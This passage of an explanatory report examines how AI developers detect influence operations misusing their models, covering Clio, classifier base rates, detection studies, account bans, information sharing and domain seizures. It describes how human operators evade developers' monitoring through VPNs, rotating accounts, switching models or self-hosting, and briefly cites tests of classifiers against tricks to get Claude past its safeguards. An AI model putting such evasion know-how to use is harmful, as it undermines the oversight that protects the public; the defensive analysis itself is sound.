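2. Another model turns the topic descriptions into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are close together when two texts have similar meanings, and the system groups descriptions that are close.
3. A model writes a title and summary for each group, with instructions to leave out personal details.
4. The system drops groups that contain too few users or conversations.
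5. It arranges the remaining groups under broader headings, which analysts can browse.

An analyst using Anthropic's Clio system might see, without reading any of the articles, that a few hundred accounts are translating political articles from Russian into French. When Anthropic tested Clio on artificial conversations with known topics, the system recovered the distribution of topics with 94 percent accuracy, compared with 5 percent for random guessing.

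Clio has found at least one coordinated network of accounts using similar prompts to write spam that would rank well in search engines, although no single conversation broke Anthropic's rules. An influence operation that fills websites with rewritten news would leave a similar pattern. Clio also helped Anthropic find mistakes in its ordinary classifiers, which sometimes missed harmful content when a user had asked for a translation. In its spring 2025 threat report, Anthropic credited Clio and other tools with helping its investigators.

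A system that hides small groups to protect privacy will also tend to hide small operations. OpenAI found only one account behind No Bell, for example. To find such a user, an analyst would need a tip or a tool that examines individual accounts.

### Why classifiers struggle

A classifier works best when the text itself shows the harm, as with a request for a nerve agent recipe, which is suspicious whoever sends it. But most requests from influence operations are ordinary. Doppelganger's users wanted translations and corrections, and CopyCop's wanted news articles rewritten with a conservative slant, which an opinion writer might also want. Because so many requests fall into this "gray zone", OpenAI looks for patterns in an actor's behaviour instead of judging single requests.

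The other difficulty is that hostile accounts are rare. Suppose that a developer has 100 million accounts and 1,000 of them belong to influence operations. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) Its classifier catches 99 percent of the hostile accounts and wrongly flags only 0.1 percent of the innocent ones. The developer wants to know the precision, which is the share of flagged accounts that really are hostile:

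precision = correct flags / (correct flags + false alarms)

The classifier correctly flags 990 accounts. But it also flags 0.1 percent of the 99,999,000 innocent accounts, or about 100,000, so the developer has some 101,000 flags and a precision of about 1 percent. If it banned every flagged account, it would cut off roughly 100 innocent customers for every hostile one. If an analyst spent ten minutes on each account instead, the review would take nearly 17,000 hours, or more than eight years of full-time work.

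A second check helps a great deal if its errors are independent of the first one's. The first classifier might look at the prompts, while the second check might test whether the text appears on known fake accounts. Suppose the second check catches 80 percent of hostile accounts and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of innocent ones. It confirms 792 of the 990 hostile accounts on the list and flags about 100 of the 100,000 innocent ones, so precision rises to 792 / 892, or about 89 percent. But the developer now misses 208 of the 1,000 hostile accounts, up from ten with the first classifier alone.

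The improvement depends heavily on the two checks being independent, which is hard to achieve. An exiled Russian journalist could trigger one check by translating articles about Ukraine and another by using a VPN, both for the same innocent reason. If the second check wrongly flagged 5 percent of the innocent accounts on the first list, instead of 0.1 percent, about 5,000 of them would remain and precision would fall to 14 percent.

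The same arithmetic explains why investigators value a good lead so much. If a tip narrows the search to 200 accounts, 20 of them hostile, the first classifier would flag about 20 accounts, probably none of them wrongly. Its precision would be about 99 percent with the same error rates, because a tenth of the accounts are hostile instead of one in 100,000.

### How well detection does in tests

Researchers have measured how well language models recognise the content of influence campaigns. For *LLM-based Detection of Manipulative Political Narratives*, Schneider, Steuber and Dreo Rodosek (2026) collected 1,255,895 posts from X, Reddit and Telegram by searching for politicians, parties and political channels. About 80 percent of the posts were in German, and most dated from the weeks before Germany's federal election of February 2025. The researchers gave an open model, Qwen3.5, a description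 of the themes that Doppelganger, Storm-1516 and other campaigns use, along with examples of legitimate criticism, and asked it to label each post.

To check the model's labels, one person judged 200 posts without seeing its answers. The model had flagged half of them. Its precision was 0.66, so about a third of its flags were wrong. Its recall, the share of manipulative posts it caught, was 0.92. The F1 score, which combines the two, was 0.77.

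The 92 percent recall figure is too high because the sample contained equal numbers of flagged and unflagged posts, while unflagged posts are far more common in the full collection. Judging by the reported scores, about six of the 100 unflagged posts in the sample were manipulative. If the model flags a tenth of all posts, then out of every 1,000 it would flag 100, 66 of them correctly, and miss 54 manipulative posts among the other 900. Its recall would be 66 out of 120, or 55 percent. This is a rough estimate, since six errors are too few to give a precise rate, but it is far below 92 percent. The researchers also replaced posts that the judge found borderline, which probably made the test easier.

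The model flagged a post that called for "remigration", a far-right slogan for sending migrants back, because the slogan matched a theme of Russian campaigns. The match was correct, but the judge labelled the post as legitimate because an ordinary voter could hold that view without belonging to any campaign. Schneider and colleagues expect their next step to remove such errors. It groups similar posts and discards those that fit no group, which left 41 narratives. But sincere opinions can also be common enough to form a group. The largest group, with 15,379 posts, accused the government of knowingly letting in violent migrants and covering up their crimes. The method can find views that appear in both Russian campaigns and German voters' posts, but it can't tell which of the two a post came from.

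Olejnik, Dong and colleagues (2026) argue in *IO Factory* that isolated messages are not enough to identify AI-driven campaigns. Their study of how campaigns develop in a simulated social network with up to 100,000 artificial users supports this argument, but they did not test a detector.

Other researchers look for coordinated accounts. *IOHunter* (Minici, Luceri and colleagues, 2025) combines a language model, which reads what accounts post, with a neural network that analyses how the accounts are connected. The combination outperformed earlier methods on influence operations from six countries, including when it was trained on some operations and tested on others. That last test is the most relevant because platforms mainly want to catch operations they haven't seen before. An AI developer could not simply copy the method, since its customers don't follow or repost each other inside a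 chatbot such as ChatGPT.

No AI developer is known to have published a detection rate or a false-alarm rate for its own monitoring of influence operations. OpenAI's threat reports describe only the operations it caught. Part of the reason is that a detection rate can't be calculated without a complete list of hostile accounts, which nobody has. A developer could still estimate and publish its false-alarm rate by having people review a random sample of flagged accounts, or at least report how many bans it reversed on appeal.

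Developers publish such figures for easier tasks. OpenAI reported in 2024 that its DALL·E 3 classifier recognised about 98 percent of the generator's images and wrongly flagged fewer than 0.5 percent of images not made by AI. Anthropic tested classifiers designed to stop users from tricking Claude into giving dangerous answers, mainly about chemical and biological weapons. In an automated test, the classifiers cut the success rate of such tricks from 86 to 4.4 percent, while refusals of ordinary users' requests rose by 0.38 percentage points. The developers could build test sets for these tasks because the evidence is in the image or the conversation, whereas the evidence about an account that translates news is mostly outside its conversations with the model.

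### Finding the sites from outside

A cloned news site needs a web address that readers will mistake for the real one, so researchers can search new domain registrations for names that resemble a news brand. A common measure of resemblance is edit distance, the number of letters added, removed or replaced to turn one name into another. Doppelganger's blld[.]live is one replacement away from Bild, and t-onlinl[.]life is one away from T-Online. For washingtonpost[.]pm the distance is zero, because the operators changed only the ending.

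Edit distance alone misses bild-news[.]ltd, which is five characters away from the original, so a search program also has to look for names that contain a brand. Short brands cause false alarms in both searches. "Bird", "bold", "wild" and "build" are each one edit away from Bild, and people often register such names for legitimate reasons. As with accounts, clones are a tiny share of what the program examines, and a person has to check the results.

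Security certificates offer another early warning. Certificate authorities, which issue them, record nearly all new certificates in public logs because major browsers reject certificates missing from these logs. Anyone can watch the logs for copycat names and often spot one before the site publishes an article. A certificate can also reveal a hidden server, as one did when Qurium traced Doppelganger's first sites.

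Researchers can find more fake sites by checking what else is hosted on the same server as a known one. But cheap hosting companies put thousands of unrelated customers on one server, so two sites with the same IP address may have nothing else in common. The link is much stronger when a server holds only a few sites and most of them imitate newspapers, or when the sites share an unusual detail, such as the way Doppelganger's operators named their video files.

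A newspaper can detect a clone whose copied page code, like Doppelganger's, loads images from the newspaper's own servers. A browser requesting an image usually sends the address of the site displaying it, so the newspaper can search its server records for unfamiliar sites that use its pictures. The operators can prevent this by storing copies of the images or by configuring their sites so that browsers don't send the address. Publishers can also hide a short script in their pages that alerts them when a page opens at another address, although an operator who reads the code can delete it.

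Geofencing and blank homepages make detection harder, because a program that checks a suspicious domain may never load the fake article. Researchers then have to judge the site by its name, certificate and server until someone finds a link to an article.

There seems to be no published accuracy figure for detecting cloned news sites specifically. The investigators of Doppelganger reported how many sites they had found, but could not know how many they had missed. *Identifying Disinformation Websites Using Infrastructure Features* (Hounsel, Holland and colleagues, 2020) describes a classifier for a similar task. It separates disinformation sites from real news sites and other websites using only registration, certificate and hosting details, which are available before a site has any readers. The classifier worked well on sites the researchers had already labelled. In a trial on live data it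 found new disinformation sites, but the researchers also ran into problems they had not solved.

Invented outlets such as CopyCop's don't imitate a real brand, so researchers need to look at what they publish. *Tracking the Takes and Trajectories of English-Language News Narratives* (Hanley, Okabe and Durumeric, 2025) covers 4,076 English-language news sites from January 2022 to July 2023. The researchers split 29 million articles into 428 million passages of up to 100 words and used a language model to turn each passage into an embedding. A second program grouped passages with similar meanings into 146,212 stories. An algorithm called NETINF then used the publication dates to estimate which sites tended to copy from which others, inferring a link when one site repeatedly ran stories shortly after another.

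The system's scores measure how well it matches stories, not how well it detects hostile sites. On a public test of whether two articles are about the same story, it reached an F1 score of 0.793. The researchers also checked 30 of its story groups and estimated that 99.3 percent of the passages were in the right group. The links between sites are harder to verify, but the method identified a network of conservative websites that pose as local newspapers and belong to one American company, Metric Media.

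This approach suits CopyCop because the network repeats its stories on many domains, and a rewritten article keeps its meaning when the wording changes. But ordinary newspapers also run the same agency report on the same day, so researchers have to distinguish syndication from coordination. The system also followed only sites from existing lists, so someone would first have to find a new CopyCop domain through its certificate, its server or a link on social media.

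## Do account bans stop an operation?

An account ban usually interrupts an operation without ending it. In the most successful published case, the operation's fake accounts stopped posting for nearly three months. Other operators have opened new accounts or switched to another company's model. Some lost little because they had barely depended on the original model.

### What a ban removes and what it leaves

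Banning an account cuts off both the customer and any software that uses it. This most affects operations that publish automatically. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a French advertising agency, LKM Company, that used Claude to write and rewrite articles for about 70 invented news sites. Every request specified the article's length, formatting and number of links so that software could publish the result. Without Claude, the sites would get no new articles of this kind until LKM connected another model.

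But the ban did not remove the 70 websites, the 70 matching X accounts or the more than 250 fake accounts that commented on them. A developer also cannot take back text that a customer has already copied. One person in Bangladesh used Claude to invent news for rural supporters of the Awami League, the party that lost power in 2024. A script then scheduled the finished videos on YouTube at least a month ahead. Unless YouTube removed them, the videos could keep appearing for weeks after Anthropic closed the accounts.

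Some operations have their own staff and broadcasters. A Russian-speaking user in the Central African Republic used Claude to produce scripts for Radio Lengo Songo, a station that the Russian mercenary group Wagner set up in 2017. Anthropic removed the account, but the station kept its journalists and its FM frequency.

A ban doesn't remove the audience either. In the Fish Food case, OpenAI compared six posts that one user had generated in a single batch. One, posted by an account with over 600,000 followers, got more than 150,000 views. Another, posted by an account with 827 followers, got 57 views. The same model wrote both, so the difference was probably due to the accounts. The operators could keep using those accounts after a ban, with text from any source.

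### What would count as success

A ban would succeed most clearly if the operation stopped posting. Checking this requires counting posts from the same accounts before and after the ban and looking for new accounts, because an operation that seems to have stopped may have moved to them.

If posting resumes, the length and timing of the gap both matter. Two weeks without posts matter more before an election than in an ordinary month.

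A ban can also raise an operation's costs, because the operators have to buy phone numbers, rebuild software or hire translators. Outsiders rarely see these costs, but they may notice fewer posts or fewer languages. Quality may also fall if the replacement model writes worse French or the staff have to write the French themselves.

Any of these changes can have causes other than the ban. A client may stop paying, or a social media platform may remove accounts in the same week as the ban. A good test therefore needs a comparison with a similar operation that kept its access to the model.

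### A2Z goes quiet, then moves

A2Z, the operation that praised Azerbaijan's government, is the best evidence that a ban can stop posting. OpenAI's *Operation “A2Z”* (2024) describes how the operators relied on the company's models to write biographies for fake accounts, analyse other people's posts, and draft and proofread replies in at least 11 languages. OpenAI found about 150 matching accounts on X and Facebook and suspected that there were more. It thought an operation of this size would probably have needed a large team without AI.

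OpenAI cut off the operators' access in early June 2024, shortly before the European Parliament elections. The accounts it had identified stopped posting and stayed silent through those elections and the British and French ones that followed. Some resumed in late August, about 12 weeks after the ban. A small number of their new posts looked AI-written, but the text had not come from OpenAI's models.

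OpenAI concluded that heavy reliance on AI had made the operation "unusually vulnerable". The timing supports this, since people commenting on European politics had good reason to keep posting during an election. But OpenAI also shared information with other companies, and Meta or X may have restricted some accounts. A programmer can often connect existing software to another company's model within days, so losing access to the model may not fully explain a 12-week pause. The operators may have feared further exposure, or a client may have told them to stop.

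The A2Z accounts' silence made little difference to voters, because the most popular one OpenAI found on X had 222 followers and most had around 20.

The people behind A2Z carried on elsewhere. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes a service that ran political personas for paying clients, using more than 100 fake accounts on X and Facebook. In October 2025 OpenAI said that this service was linked to the same actor as A2Z. The new operation was about as large as the old one, but it also used Claude to decide how the accounts should react to other people's posts. The accounts engaged with tens of thousands of real users, although none of their content went viral.

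Neither company has published when the operators began using Claude, so it is unclear whether Claude wrote the August 2024 posts. Anthropic also banned the service, so the operators lost access to two leading developers' models in less than a year. Between the two bans, however, they rebuilt what the first had interrupted.

### Operators who came back to ChatGPT

Stop News, the Russian operation with invented news outlets for Africa and Britain, returned to OpenAI after the company first banned its accounts in mid-2024. OpenAI described a new set of accounts in October 2025. The operators were still writing for the same news brands but had changed their methods.

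Viginum noticed that the operation's use of AI images fell sharply after Meta and OpenAI published their reports. The operators may have decided that the cartoons made them too easy to recognise. They lost little by using fewer, since the illustrated posts had attracted few likes or views.

Short videos took their place. The operators pasted a long Russian text into ChatGPT and asked for a video script, a French translation, and a description and hashtags to help people find the video. In the most elaborate cases, they cut the script into two-sentence pieces and had ChatGPT write a video generator prompt for each one. An AI-generated newsreader presented many of the videos. OpenAI's models had not produced the newsreader, and OpenAI could not tell which company's model had.

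The results were still modest, but not clearly worse than before. The operation's main X account had 172 followers in August 2025, and none of its posts had more than four reposts. Its YouTube and TikTok channels had about 1,900 followers each, compared with 2,100 in total for the Facebook and Instagram accounts and pages that Meta had removed in 2024. The 50 YouTube videos had about 255,000 views in total. OpenAI downgraded the operation to Category 2 to correct a mistake in the first rating, not because of the ban.

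The Iranian operation Storm-2035 returned more than once after OpenAI banned its accounts in August 2024. OpenAI's *Iranian influence nexus* (2025), published in February 2025, reports five more bans of accounts that wrote for Storm-2035 and another Iranian operation, the International Union of Virtual Media. OpenAI's *STORM-2035* (2025) describes a further group, present by June 2025, whose users asked in Persian for about a dozen tweets at a time on subjects such as Scottish independence and the rights of Latinos in the United States.

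The operation seemed to have shrunk. In 2024 its users wrote for five websites as well as X and Instagram, but a year later OpenAI found their comments only on X, where a typical post had 150 to 350 views and no likes. OpenAI rated the new activity Category 1, down from the low end of Category 2. However, it noticed that the operators were taking more care to keep their different lines of work separate. They may have been writing website articles with another model or through accounts that OpenAI had not found.

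Operators who return after a ban often repeat their old habits, which helps the developer find them. In July 2024 OpenAI banned accounts that were writing large numbers of posts in support of Rwanda's governing party before an election. It then found and banned new accounts that were generating similar posts.

### Campaigns that went on without ChatGPT

A developer can also refuse a single request and leave the account open. In mid-October 2025 the user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT for help with a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who has since become Japan's prime minister. Takaichi had criticised the state of human rights in Inner Mongolia, a region of northern China. The plan had six parts, which included posing as foreign residents to send Japanese politicians complaints about her position on immigration, and stirring up anger over US tariffs.

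ChatGPT refused to help. At the end of the month, the user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign. The report covered all six parts except Inner Mongolia. It also named a hashtag meaning "right-wing symbiont", which OpenAI then found in a small number of posts from late October onwards on X, Blogspot and the Japanese art site Pixiv. The refusal delayed the campaign by two weeks at most.

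The campaign failed to attract attention, but there is little reason to credit ChatGPT's refusal. Its most popular meme on Pixiv had 108 views, and no video on one of its YouTube channels had more than four. The user reported that social media platforms had removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts in the first few days. The hashtag was first written in awkward Japanese, and accounts began using a more natural version in November. ChatGPT might have caught the awkward wording earlier, but the request it refused was for a plan.

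The user also claimed that 300 people in one province worked on such operations, and that teams there had tried DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, Chinese models that anyone can download. OpenAI could not confirm these claims. If they are roughly right, the campaign had enough staff and software to operate without ChatGPT.

This case also shows a drawback of banning quickly. Because the account was still open two weeks after the refusal, OpenAI learned that the campaign had gone ahead. An immediate ban would have kept it from learning this and from getting the hashtag that led to the posts. OpenAI has not said whether it left the account open on purpose.

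Nine-emdash Line also stayed active after a ban. The network, probably run from China, used ChatGPT to write posts attacking the Philippine president, Ferdinand Marcos, and Hong Kong's democracy activists. After OpenAI banned its ChatGPT accounts, the news site Philstar.com found that some of its X accounts were still active. The network also shared videos that OpenAI's models had not made, including one that the Philippine government had denounced as fake. A2Z, which relied on OpenAI's models for far more of its work, stopped posting after its ban. Two cases are too few to establish a rule, but they fit OpenAI's explanation that operations are vulnerable when they depend on a model.

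### What it costs to switch

Opening another account with the same developer is the easiest response to a ban. Anthropic blocks access from Iran, so users there registered with VPNs and foreign phone numbers. The Bangladeshi operator rotated through 29 Claude accounts and could have lost several without much trouble. Anthropic expects the operator to try again and has built detections based on the operation's behavior, such as its fixed batches of 15 headlines, three full stories and 15 image prompts. To evade these detections, the operator would have to change the software as well as the phone number.

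An operator who moves to another developer after a ban has to adapt their instructions to a different model. The new developer also has investigators, who may already have a description of the operation. A tip from OpenAI about people who had returned after a ban led Anthropic to a user who was asking for tweets about Kenyan politics in batches of 50. Many operators already use several companies' models, as Stop News did for its videos, so losing access to one may affect them much less.

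Only a self-hosted model takes an operator out of the developers' sight, which is the route CopyCop appears to have taken. Computing power is a small obstacle. LKM's network published at least 8,913 articles. If each was 700 words long, that makes about 6.2 million words, or 8.3 million tokens, the word fragments in which language models write (about four for every three English words). A small model on one good graphics card might produce 50 tokens a second:

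8,300,000 / 50 = 166,000 seconds, or about 46 hours

Months of LKM's output would therefore take one machine about two days. The length and speed are assumptions, but if either were wrong by a factor of five, the work would still take at most about ten days. The operator also needs somebody who can install and maintain the model, and may have to accept mistakes like those in CopyCop's articles.

Some operators who could probably run their own models still prefer ChatGPT. The strategy described in the Takaichi case favours Chinese models on local machines, but in June 2026 OpenAI reported on Chinese users who reached ChatGPT through VPNs to write about American data centres and tariffs. OpenAI said it could not determine why they chose ChatGPT. They may have found it more convenient or its English better, and in either case a ban would take away that advantage.

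### Do the cases support the developers or their critics?

Developers defend bans by arguing that they slow operators down, help investigators learn how an operation works and expose it to the public. The A2Z case supports the first claim, and so does Storm-2035, if its operators really had to give up their websites. But the developers' cases contain little direct evidence that bans raise operators' costs. OpenAI has not published any message in which an operator complains about the price of regaining access.

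Anthropic also argues that developers can act early because they see material before it appears on social media. It says it stopped LKM's network before the sites could build an audience. But by 11 September 2025, LKM's sites were publishing almost identical articles within three minutes of each other. Anthropic's report covers operations it disrupted from December 2025 onwards, so the network had at least 11 weeks, and probably longer, to find readers. Most of its articles drew little visible response, so it may have been failing before Anthropic acted.

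The case for learning about operations is stronger, but developers learn by watching accounts, and a ban ends that. They can still use what they learned to recognise the operators when they return, as OpenAI did in Rwanda.

Exposing an operation lets outsiders check its claims. After OpenAI described the International Burke Institute, *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations*, from the US think tank the Council on Foreign Relations, confirmed that the institute's list included at least three of the Council's current and former experts, none of whom had heard of the institute. This made the institute less useful as a front, whatever happened to its ChatGPT accounts. But publicity can also please the operators. One Storm-2035 user asked ChatGPT for an article arguing that Microsoft's exposure of the operation proved Iran's cyber operations were more impactful than Russia's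 or China's. OpenAI did not find the article online.

Critics think determined operators will move elsewhere. The security expert Bruce Schneier argued in *Report on the Malicious Uses of AI* (2025) that threat reports offered only a brief view of operations, because within a year operators would run their own models and "we won't have this kind of visibility". His timing was too pessimistic, since OpenAI and Anthropic were still finding Russian, Chinese and Iranian operators on their services more than a year later. But the developers can't count the operators who have left, so finding new cases doesn't show that few have.

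A2Z, Stop News and Storm-2035 all came back in some form, which supports the critics' view that bans don't end operations. The cases also support the developers' more modest claim that a ban can disrupt an operation for weeks or months if the operation relies heavily on one company's model. The effect is probably smaller for most cloned news sites, because their operators can copy the pages without AI. Doppelganger was still running campaigns in July 2024, after OpenAI announced its bans in May.

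### How outsiders could test a ban

Only the developers can see most of this evidence, such as when they closed an account, which posts contained text from it and whether the same people came back. OpenAI's report on A2Z gives no daily post counts, so nobody outside the company can check how completely the operation stopped posting.

With the right data, a researcher could compare the accounts that used a model's text with similar accounts whose operators kept their access:

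effect = (T₁ − T₀) − (C₁ − C₀)

The estimated effect of a ban is (T₁ − T₀) − (C₁ − C₀), where T₀ and T₁ are the affected accounts' average posts per day before and after the ban, and C₀ and C₁ are the same averages for the comparison accounts. In an invented example, the affected accounts fall from 400 posts a day to 40, while the comparison accounts fall from 200 to 150 because an election has ended. The effect would be −360 − (−50) = −310, so the ban would explain 310 of the 360-post drop. This estimate is valid only if the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the ban. The comparison accounts should also belong to a different operation, because staff who moved from banned work to other accounts in the same operation would make the ban look more effective than it was.

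A researcher would need the following:

- the date of each ban
- the social media accounts and websites that the developer matched to the banned users, and how much of their material came from its model
- the dates on which social media companies removed or restricted those accounts
- archived posts, including deleted ones
- the date on which the developer first saw the same operators return

LKM would be a good first case to test, since its sites are public and Anthropic offers a full list of the domains and X accounts. Someone could count the articles each site published per week and see whether publishing stopped after the ban. But the test requires the exact date of the ban, which Anthropic has not published.

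Developers have a reason to hold back some of this information. Operators already know which of their ChatGPT or Claude accounts have stopped working, but a list of matched social media accounts would show them which ones the investigators had missed. A developer could share the list with selected researchers or publish it after a year. The list would have to include bans after which posting continued, because including only successes would make bans look more effective than they are.

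## What do information sharing and domain seizures achieve?

An operation banned by an AI developer keeps its websites, social media accounts and money, which only other companies or a government can take away. Sharing information has helped companies find operations and connect ones that had looked separate. Seizures have taken web addresses from operators, but Doppelganger had replacements online within about a day of the largest seizure.

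### Who holds which part

| Holder | What it can see | What it can cut off |
|---|---|---|
| Domain sellers (registrars) | The buyer's stated name, payments and logins | The web address |
| Hosting companies | The server and its traffic | The server |
| AI developers | Prompts, outputs and login details | Access to the model |
| Social media platforms | Accounts, advertisements and links | Posts, pages and advertisements |
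| Governments | Company records, by court order, and intelligence | Domains, through a court, and money, through sanctions |
| Independent researchers | Public pages, certificates and posts | Nothing directly |

Operators can spread their domains across several companies. DomainTools studied 48 Doppelganger domains and found that they were bought from several sellers, including GoDaddy, Namecheap, Dynadot and Porkbun, and pointed to 34 different IP addresses. Privacy services hid nearly all the buyers' details. Any one seller would have noticed a few odd purchases at most.

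### What companies share, and how

Investigators mostly share domains, account names and samples of text. A domain is the easiest to share because it is already public, and another company can search its own records for it in seconds. But domains go out of date quickly, and almost all of Meta's Doppelganger indicators were throwaway redirect domains. A text sample can reveal more, because a platform can search for every account that posted the same sentence, including accounts the developer never found, though this fails if the operators reworded it.

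Companies often share these details privately. A private tip is quick and doesn't warn the operators, but outsiders can't check it. Companies publish other details. Meta posts files of indicators on GitHub, a code-sharing website, and OpenAI listed four Stop News domains, such as newstop[.]africa, in its October 2024 report. A small hosting company with no contacts at Meta can use such a list, but the operators can also use it to learn which domains to drop.

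The best-known formal agreement dates from February 2024, when 20 technology companies signed an accord on AI and elections at the Munich Security Conference. The companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta, TikTok and X, promised among other things to look for ways to share technical signals about deceptive AI content. The accord was voluntary and set no penalties. It covered AI-made audio, video and images that faked candidates or election officials or gave false information about how to vote. It generally did not cover written articles on cloned news sites, such as a fake Le Monde.

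The accord's title limited it to the 2024 elections, and the companies have announced no successor for the 2026 US midterms. In October 2026 senior Democrats in Congress pressed social media companies and AI developers to strengthen their safeguards against foreign influence and deceptive AI content (DiMolfetta 2026, *Democrats warn tech firms of election security 'backsliding' ahead of midterms*).

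### Storm-2035, company by company

The Iranian operation Storm-2035 is the clearest published example of companies adding to each other's findings.

1. In August 2024 Microsoft published a set of domains that it attributed to an Iranian influence operation.
2. OpenAI looked for ChatGPT accounts connected with those websites. It found the users who were writing the sites' articles, and saw that they also wrote comments for accounts on X and one on Instagram.
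3. OpenAI described this activity to other companies.
4. Meta confirmed that the Instagram account, which posed as a supporter of Scottish independence, was linked to an Iranian campaign that it had already taken down.

Nobody had publicly connected the two campaigns before. Microsoft knew about the websites and Meta knew about the old campaign, but only OpenAI could see the ChatGPT activity that linked them. OpenAI's *Disrupting a covert Iranian influence operation* (2024) announced the bans on 16 August, only a week after Microsoft's report. According to Axios' *OpenAI deactivates ChatGPT accounts linked to Iranian disinformation operation* (2024), this was the first operation focused on the US elections that OpenAI had removed.

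OpenAI's October report gives both 2021 and December 2022 as the date of the older campaign, and OpenAI's *Operation “STORM-2035”* (2024) repeats the later date. The earlier one is probably right, because OpenAI links to a Meta report on December 2021.

The chain did more to inform investigators than to protect voters, because few people had noticed the posts and the operators were using ChatGPT again within a year.

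### Leads from Meta

Two of the Russian cases began with information from Meta. Meta described Stop News in its threat report for the second quarter of 2024, and OpenAI then searched for the same operators among its own users. Meta could see only the operators' Facebook and Instagram accounts, and OpenAI could add information about their website articles, comments on X and advertising work for Russian companies.

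OpenAI's investigation of No Bell began with a lead that Meta gave it directly. Meta could see that people in Russia and Ukraine managed some of the supposedly African Facebook pages, and it banned the pages. OpenAI could see the articles that the user wrote for African news sites, which never passed through Facebook. Without OpenAI's findings, the operation would have looked like a few failed Facebook pages.

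### How many cases begin with a tip

OpenAI's October 2024 report states how the company found each of its 11 cases:

- Private tips led to three cases, all of them hacking groups.
- Public reports led to four: Storm-2035, Stop News, the Rwandan election posts (which researchers at Clemson University had described) and the hoax about the Russian account that hadn't paid for ChatGPT.
- OpenAI's own investigations found the other four, including A2Z and a network that posted attacks on the late Alexei Navalny's anti-corruption foundation.

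Outside leads therefore account for seven of the 11 cases, including four of the eight that OpenAI listed as influence operations. The sample is small, and OpenAI chose the 11 cases from more than 20 operations it disrupted that year. Its later reports can't be used to extend the count. In the February 2026 report, No Bell is the only influence operation for which OpenAI credits another company's lead. The June 2026 report does not explain how OpenAI found either of the two Chinese clusters it covers.

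Even a complete count of successes that began with a tip would not show how often tips succeed. A company that receives a list of domains, searches its records and finds nothing has no case to publish. The seven published cases could have come from ten leads or from a thousand. Companies also have little reason to announce that they overlooked a good lead.

Information sharing may have fallen short in the A2Z case. OpenAI passed information about A2Z to other companies after its ban, but the same actor still ran a similar service on Claude. Nobody has said whether Anthropic received this information. It might not have helped, since a list of old X accounts would not identify a customer who signed up for Claude under a new name.

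### The seizure of 32 domains

On 4 September 2024 the Justice Department announced that it was seizing 32 domains connected with Doppelganger, including washingtonpost[.]pm, which had carried the House of Cards article. The FBI had to show a judge probable cause in an affidavit. A warrant lets the government take control of an address through the company that administers its ending, such as .com or .media, and visitors then see a seizure notice. The operators keep their articles, their staff and usually their server, so they need only another address to continue.

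CircleID's *A DNS Investigation of the 32 Doppelganger Websites* notes that some of the seized sites copied no real news outlet. Trademark law did not apply to these sites, so prosecutors relied on their other legal ground, money laundering, which they based on payments that broke US sanctions.

DFRLab's *Doppelganger websites persist one month following US government seizures* (2024) identified 12 replacement sites, most of them online within 24 hours of the seizures. The operators kept the old names and changed the endings, so acrosstheline[.]press became acrosstheline[.]cc. They registered some of the new domains within seconds of each other, and all but one used Namecheap, an American company. The new sites had the same Google Analytics account numbers as the old ones, and some pages still loaded pictures from the seized addresses.

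DomainTools thinks the operators either held spare domains or could buy them quickly. The second seems more likely, since DFRLab found that they registered all 12 domains within a day of the seizure. One operator paid about $5 per domain in 2023, and at that price all 12 would have cost about $60.

DFRLab also found that the sites published as many articles as before. By 30 September RRN had more than 31,000, counting each language version separately, and most of the others had between 1,080 and 1,242. DFRLab took these figures from sitemaps, files that list a website's pages for search engines. The operators had moved their old archives to the new addresses, so they could have hidden a short break by backdating a few articles. But they were certainly writing new ones, because 50 States of Lie published a piece mocking Tim Walz's performance in the vice-presidential debate on 1 October.

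The replacements that DFRLab names are all invented outlets. The operators may have given up more of their clones than of their other sites, which would fit the shift towards invented outlets that had already begun. But Doppelganger hid its clones from search engines, so a study based on sitemaps could easily have missed new ones. DomainTools found a burst of new registrations in September 2024. Clones make up about 60 percent of its whole sample, but it does not give the share for that month.

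### Did fewer people visit?

No published study compares the number of visitors before and after the seizure. DFRLab saw no sign that the new sites' articles spread widely on social media, and X had suspended many of the accounts linked to them. But few people had shared Doppelganger's articles before September either, so this isn't evidence that sharing fell.

Seizures of a different kind of site suggest that a site can lose most of its visitors even if it quickly returns at a new address. Police in several countries have twice seized groups of "booter" sites, which sell attacks that flood a website with traffic. More than half of the sites seized in the first wave came back, typically within a day, but the new addresses had 80 to 90 percent fewer visitors.

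Doppelganger probably lost less from domain seizures than booters do. A booter has regular customers who know its address or search for it, and it loses them when the address changes. Doppelganger's readers, most of whom had not chosen to visit the site, arrived through redirect chains that the operators controlled and could point at a new address.

The data needed to settle this exists. The operators used the same Google Analytics IDs on their old and new sites, so Google may be able to compare visits to them. The operators' Keitaro software also counted clicks on each campaign, and the Bavarian intelligence service obtained records of these clicks, but only up to July 2024.

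### Sanctions and hosting companies

Sanctions freeze a person's or company's assets and forbid others to do business with them. The EU and US sanctions on the Social Design Agency and Structura did not stop the work. The Bavarian data show thousands of Doppelganger campaigns in the year after the EU acted in July 2023, and the agency was still drawing up plans in April 2026. The sanctions probably had little effect on its income, since the Russian state paid for the work and the operators bought Western services under false names. They helped more in court, because they made an otherwise ordinary payment for a domain evidence of a crime.

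Pressure on hosting companies seems to have hurt the operation more. Qurium's *Exposing The Evil Empire of Doppelganger Disinformation* (2024) found that it used newly created Russian providers inside Europe's largest data centres, whose owners had reputations to protect, rather than a hidden site in Russia. The dead links that EDMO found on X in early November came after this report.

Those dead links may be consistent with DFRLab's finding that publishing had not slowed, because the article sites could stay online while the redirects that brought readers to them failed. The operators would then have kept publishing for almost no readers. The findings are also a month apart, so this explanation is likely but not proven.

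Hosting companies can evade pressure too. In May 2025 the EU sanctioned Stark Industries, a web host that it accused of serving Russian disinformation and hacking groups. Recorded Future reported that summer that the company had moved much of its business to a new brand after a leak gave it advance warning of the sanctions.

### What the US government stopped doing

Until 2025, several US agencies tracked foreign influence operations and warned companies, election offices or the public about them. Most of that work has ended or shrunk:

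- **December 2024:** Congress let the mandate of the State Department's Global Engagement Center, which tracked foreign propaganda, expire. A smaller successor closed in April 2025.
- **February 2025:** Attorney General Pam Bondi disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force, which had passed the names of suspected foreign accounts to social media companies.
- **Early 2025:** CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, put its election disinformation staff on leave and stopped funding a service that sent threat warnings to state and local election offices.
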